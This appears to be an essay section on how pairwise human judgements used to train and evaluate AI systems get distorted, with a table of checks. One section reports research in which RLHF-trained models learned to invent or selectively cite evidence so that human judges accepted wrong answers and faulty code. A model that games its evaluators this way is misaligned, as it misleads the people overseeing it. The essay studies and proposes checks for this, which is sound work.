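How much annotators agree can depend heavily on the question they are asked. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), three annotators per item gave separate preferences for content, style and copy-editing. Their agreement was 0.779 for content, 0.641 for style and 0.400 for copy-editing, where 1 would be perfect. If they had been asked only which text was better, each annotator would have decided how much weight to give each of the three.

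Instructions and training can also affect how strongly judges express a preference. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, judges from one company often called an answer "better", while judges from another more often chose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their judges differently, though the second company's tasks may also have been easier. A reward model that uses the strength of preferences could learn this difference between the judges as if it were a difference between the answers.

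A team can give a random half of its judges a vague question and the other half a specific one, such as which molecule they would make first if both were equally active. If the judges given the specific question agree with each other much more often, those given the vague one were probably interpreting it in different ways. But a question that names a criterion may also exclude the unarticulated part of the judgement, so higher agreement is not always an improvement.

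### Which pairs are counted

Agreement also depends on how different the two items are. Two judges who both follow the Bradley–Terry model will agree on about 53% of pairs if the items' scores differ by 0.5, and on about 79% if the scores differ by 2. A company could therefore make its judges look much better by pairing good work with bad.

In real data, the link can be weaker than this calculation suggests. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) asked students which of two rewritten posts sounded more like the original author. The students agreed more when the styles of the two rewrites were further apart, but the correlation was only 0.17.

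Filtering judgements after collection has a larger effect. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, usually three to five people judged each pair, and their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.489 before filtering. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs on which even these three differed widely. This raised kappa to 0.843, and removing pairs without a clear overall winner raised it to 0.878.

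Such a filter can produce agreement where none exists. If five people choose between two items by tossing coins, at least three will always give the same answer, so keeping only the three most similar answers will always show perfect agreement. The *HelpSteer2-Preference* judges were clearly not guessing, since their raw kappa was well above zero, but 0.878 measures agreement in the filtered data rather than between any two judges. We also can't compare the 0.89 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which used similar filtering, with the unfiltered 0.248 for the designers in DesignPref.

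Filtering may still help training, because it removes careless answers. For unarticulated judgements, though, it may also remove cases where professionals have different tastes or where one of them noticed something the others missed. A team can limit the harm by drawing a few hundred pairs at random from the work it will later judge, and reporting agreement on all of them before removing any.

### Length, formatting and tone

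Longer work often wins comparisons, and it is hard to tell whether it deserves to. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 answered 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a contract, with instructions to make the answers excellent, good or intermediate. In comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers with a rubric, that answer scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for scoring one answer.

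The higher-level answers were also longer, which might explain part of this apparent success for comparisons. The researchers therefore generated new versions of the lower-level answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, and some of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these pairs. Suppose the excellent answer wins 70% of comparisons when it is longer and 46% when it is shorter. If being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts, it would win 58% at equal length, so length accounts for 12 points of its 20-point lead over chance when it is longer.

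Under this assumption, Yang and colleagues estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the higher-level answer was associated with length. If this share applied to all the comparisons, the lawyers would have preferred the higher-level answer only about 56% of the time when both answers were equally long. That is close to the rubric's result, although length may have influenced the rubric scores too.

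Yang and colleagues don't call this a bias, because a legal analysis that covers more exceptions may have to be longer. The same difficulty affects attempts to correct for length. *BA-DPO* (2026) compares several corrections on human choices between chatbot answers. One method, R-DPO, removed 77 to 89% of the extra length that ordinary training had added, but the trained model was then biased towards the shorter answer in pairs that differed in length.

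Polished language can also influence judges' choices. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had improved over the originals, especially for clarity and excitement. This preference is reasonable if the team wants to measure clarity, but a problem if the judges are supposed to choose the better research.

Asking judges what influenced them is unreliable. *The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality* notes that examiners would probably avoid mentioning handwriting, for example, because doing so could cast doubt on their expertise. Researchers can instead change one feature of a script, leave the rest alone and see whether its score changes. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* examined appearance, handwriting, spelling and grammar, and whether a pupil had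 left a question blank or answered it wrongly. Such experiments have found that judges treat a blank as worse than a wrong answer, although normally neither earns a mark.

With texts, a team can have a language model rewrite both items in the same plain style and at the same length, much as TIGER did before scoring research ideas. If professionals often pick a different winner when they compare the rewrites, many of their original choices were probably based on style. But rewriting can also change the content, for example by turning "may" into "is", so that a scientist judges a different claim from the one the author made. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) is about how language models distort the certainty of claims in this way. A professional should therefore check a sample of the rewrites.

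### Wrong answers that convince people

The risk is greater when the choices train a generator, because it may learn to produce whatever misleads the judges. In 2024, Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common name for training a generator against a reward model.

In one of the researchers' tasks, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. The researchers trained one model using a reward model based on general chatbot preferences, and another using a reward model based on judgements of such arguments. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the story and received a bonus for being right.

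Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points with the general reward model and 6.0 with the specific one, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward model and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specific one. The trained models had learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly. In a programming task, where the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, the share of faulty programs that people accepted rose by 18.3 points.

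Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the program had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all. Under these conditions a generator can't learn to answer correctly, so it can improve its score only by making its answers more convincing. The original study's first author replied that leaving out the story was intentional, since people in earlier research had not been able to read the whole story either.

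When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Even with the shortened stories, the newer model's accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, though it was still little better than guessing. Chandna and colleagues tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

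The original study therefore shows that hurried judges can be misled by a generator that has learned to produce convincing arguments without being able to produce the right answer. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a generator. A team can check for this problem in its own work by setting aside items with known errors and recording how often its professionals accept them before and after each round of training. A rise would be a warning, although the test can't include errors that nobody has found.

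### Tired, hurried or badly paid judges

Professionals get tired, and a tired judge may start to favour the option on one side or rely on an easy cue such as length. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, let judges take breaks and put the comparisons in a different order for each group of judges. Repeating pairs early and late in a session shows whether these measures are enough. If a chemist repeats 85% of her choices from the first half hour but only 65% of those from the third hour, the sessions are too long.

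Haste is harder to identify because experts can work quickly without being careless. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the lawyers may have been faster at comparisons partly because they relied on shortcuts such as length. Recording times will show that someone compared two contracts in five seconds, but not that someone left the page open while doing something else. *From 'May' to 'Is'* therefore also recorded time away from the screen, and excluded three people for spending too much time away and one for quickly giving the same answer repeatedly.

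Paying per comparison can encourage judges to rush. At $2 per comparison, a designer who spends two minutes on each earns $60 an hour, and one who spends 20 seconds earns $360. Paying by the hour removes this incentive but gives judges a reason to work slowly.

Bonuses can distort answers in other ways. In the programming task of Wen, Zhong and colleagues, a judge earned $9 for being fully confident and right, $1 for being fully confident and wrong, and $2 for admitting to being unsure. Someone with no idea would earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence. The researchers set these bonuses to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn that the confidence ratings are not true probabilities.

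A company can't offer such a bonus when nobody knows the right answer. It might reward agreement with other judges instead, but this would encourage a designer to guess what her colleagues will choose rather than use her own taste. Entry tests can have the same effect. Participants in *From 'May' to 'Is'* had to match the majority on at least four of five examples. This is reasonable when the question is which text sounds more confident, but for design it would exclude people with unusual taste. Such a test would also admit about 19% of people who picked between two answers at random.

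A careful professional may still be judging work outside her specialty. In one condition of *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred the style of human writing to that of AI writing 72.0% of the time, compared with only 52.7% for lay judges. Lay judges more often praised texts as clear or easy to follow, while experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective and whether the tone was earned. A lawyer who specialises in mergers could likewise judge a criminal defence by its readability. *JudgmentBench* let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise, which only works if they don't lose pay by skipping. Testing judges on a few pairs that specialists have already agreed on would show who can judge the subject, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes that the specialists share.

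### Judges who ask an AI system

A judge can also paste both items into a chatbot and copy its answer. The best recent evidence concerns online workers who write text. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from such workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had, so less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

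We can't tell from this how many professionals use AI for pairwise comparisons. They may take more pride in their work than anonymous online workers do, but their time is also worth more, and they might want to hand over a task like comparing two long reports. AI use is also harder to detect in a choice than in text. Of the 44 researchers, 28 had noticed an AI-like writing style and 28 had noticed unusually fast answers. A choice has no writing style, so only the second of these signs could reveal AI use in comparisons.

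*HelpSteer3-Preference* prohibited judges from using AI, a rule that is easy to make but hard to enforce. Velutharambath and colleagues add that warning people against AI may even give them the idea of using it. Some researchers disabled copying and pasting, but a judge can still photograph the screen and give the photo to an AI.

A better test is to run several leading language models on the same pairs. If one designer agrees with a model on 85% of pairs and her colleagues agree with it on only 55%, she may be using it. But her own taste may happen to match the model's choices, so the team could ask her to judge another batch under supervision. If her agreement with the model then falls sharply, she probably used it for the earlier pairs.

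Order effects may be another clue that a professional is using a chatbot to make her choices. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which language models chose between texts. The order of the texts decided 40% of the choices in the median run, and the share ranged from 8 to 84% across runs. If a professional always pastes the left item into the chatbot first, her choices may depend on the side far more than a careful person's would. But a professional who asks the chatbot twice, with the order reversed, would not be caught this way.

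Undetected AI use by professionals would be especially misleading in a study that tests whether an AI judge can replace them, because the AI judge would partly be compared with itself and would seem to agree with the professionals very well.

### Checks for each distortion

| Distortion | Sign in the data | Check | What the check can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the screen | A judge picks one side much more than half the time | Shuffle the sides and repeat some pairs with sides swapped | Weak habits on close pairs, and judges who remember the first showing |
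| Seeing items together | Comparisons and separate scores give different orders | Have another group judge each item alone | Which order is right |
| A third item | The winner of a pair depends on what else is on the screen | Show some pairs with and without a third item | The influence of items judged earlier |
| Vague question | Agreement rises when the question is more specific | Give two wordings to random halves of the judges | Criteria that both wordings leave out |
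| Easy or filtered pairs | Agreement is much lower on random, unfiltered pairs | Report agreement on a random sample before removing anything | Whether future work will resemble the sample |
| Length, formatting and tone | Winners change when style or length changes | Rewrite both items in the same style and at equal length | Changes in meaning, and quality that needs the extra length |
| Persuasive errors | Judges accept more known errors after training | Include items of known quality before and after training | Errors that nobody has found |
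| Fatigue and haste | Self-agreement falls late in a session, or answers are implausibly fast | Repeat pairs early and late, and record times | A shortcut that a judge uses consistently |
| Pay | Speed or choices differ between payment schemes | Assign judges at random to different schemes | Pressures that all the schemes share |
| Work outside a specialty | A judge does worse on pairs from that field | Include pairs that specialists have settled | Mistakes that the specialists share |
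| AI-made judgements | A judge agrees with a language model much more than colleagues do | Run several models on the same pairs, and supervise some sessions | Use of an untested model, or occasional use on hard pairs |
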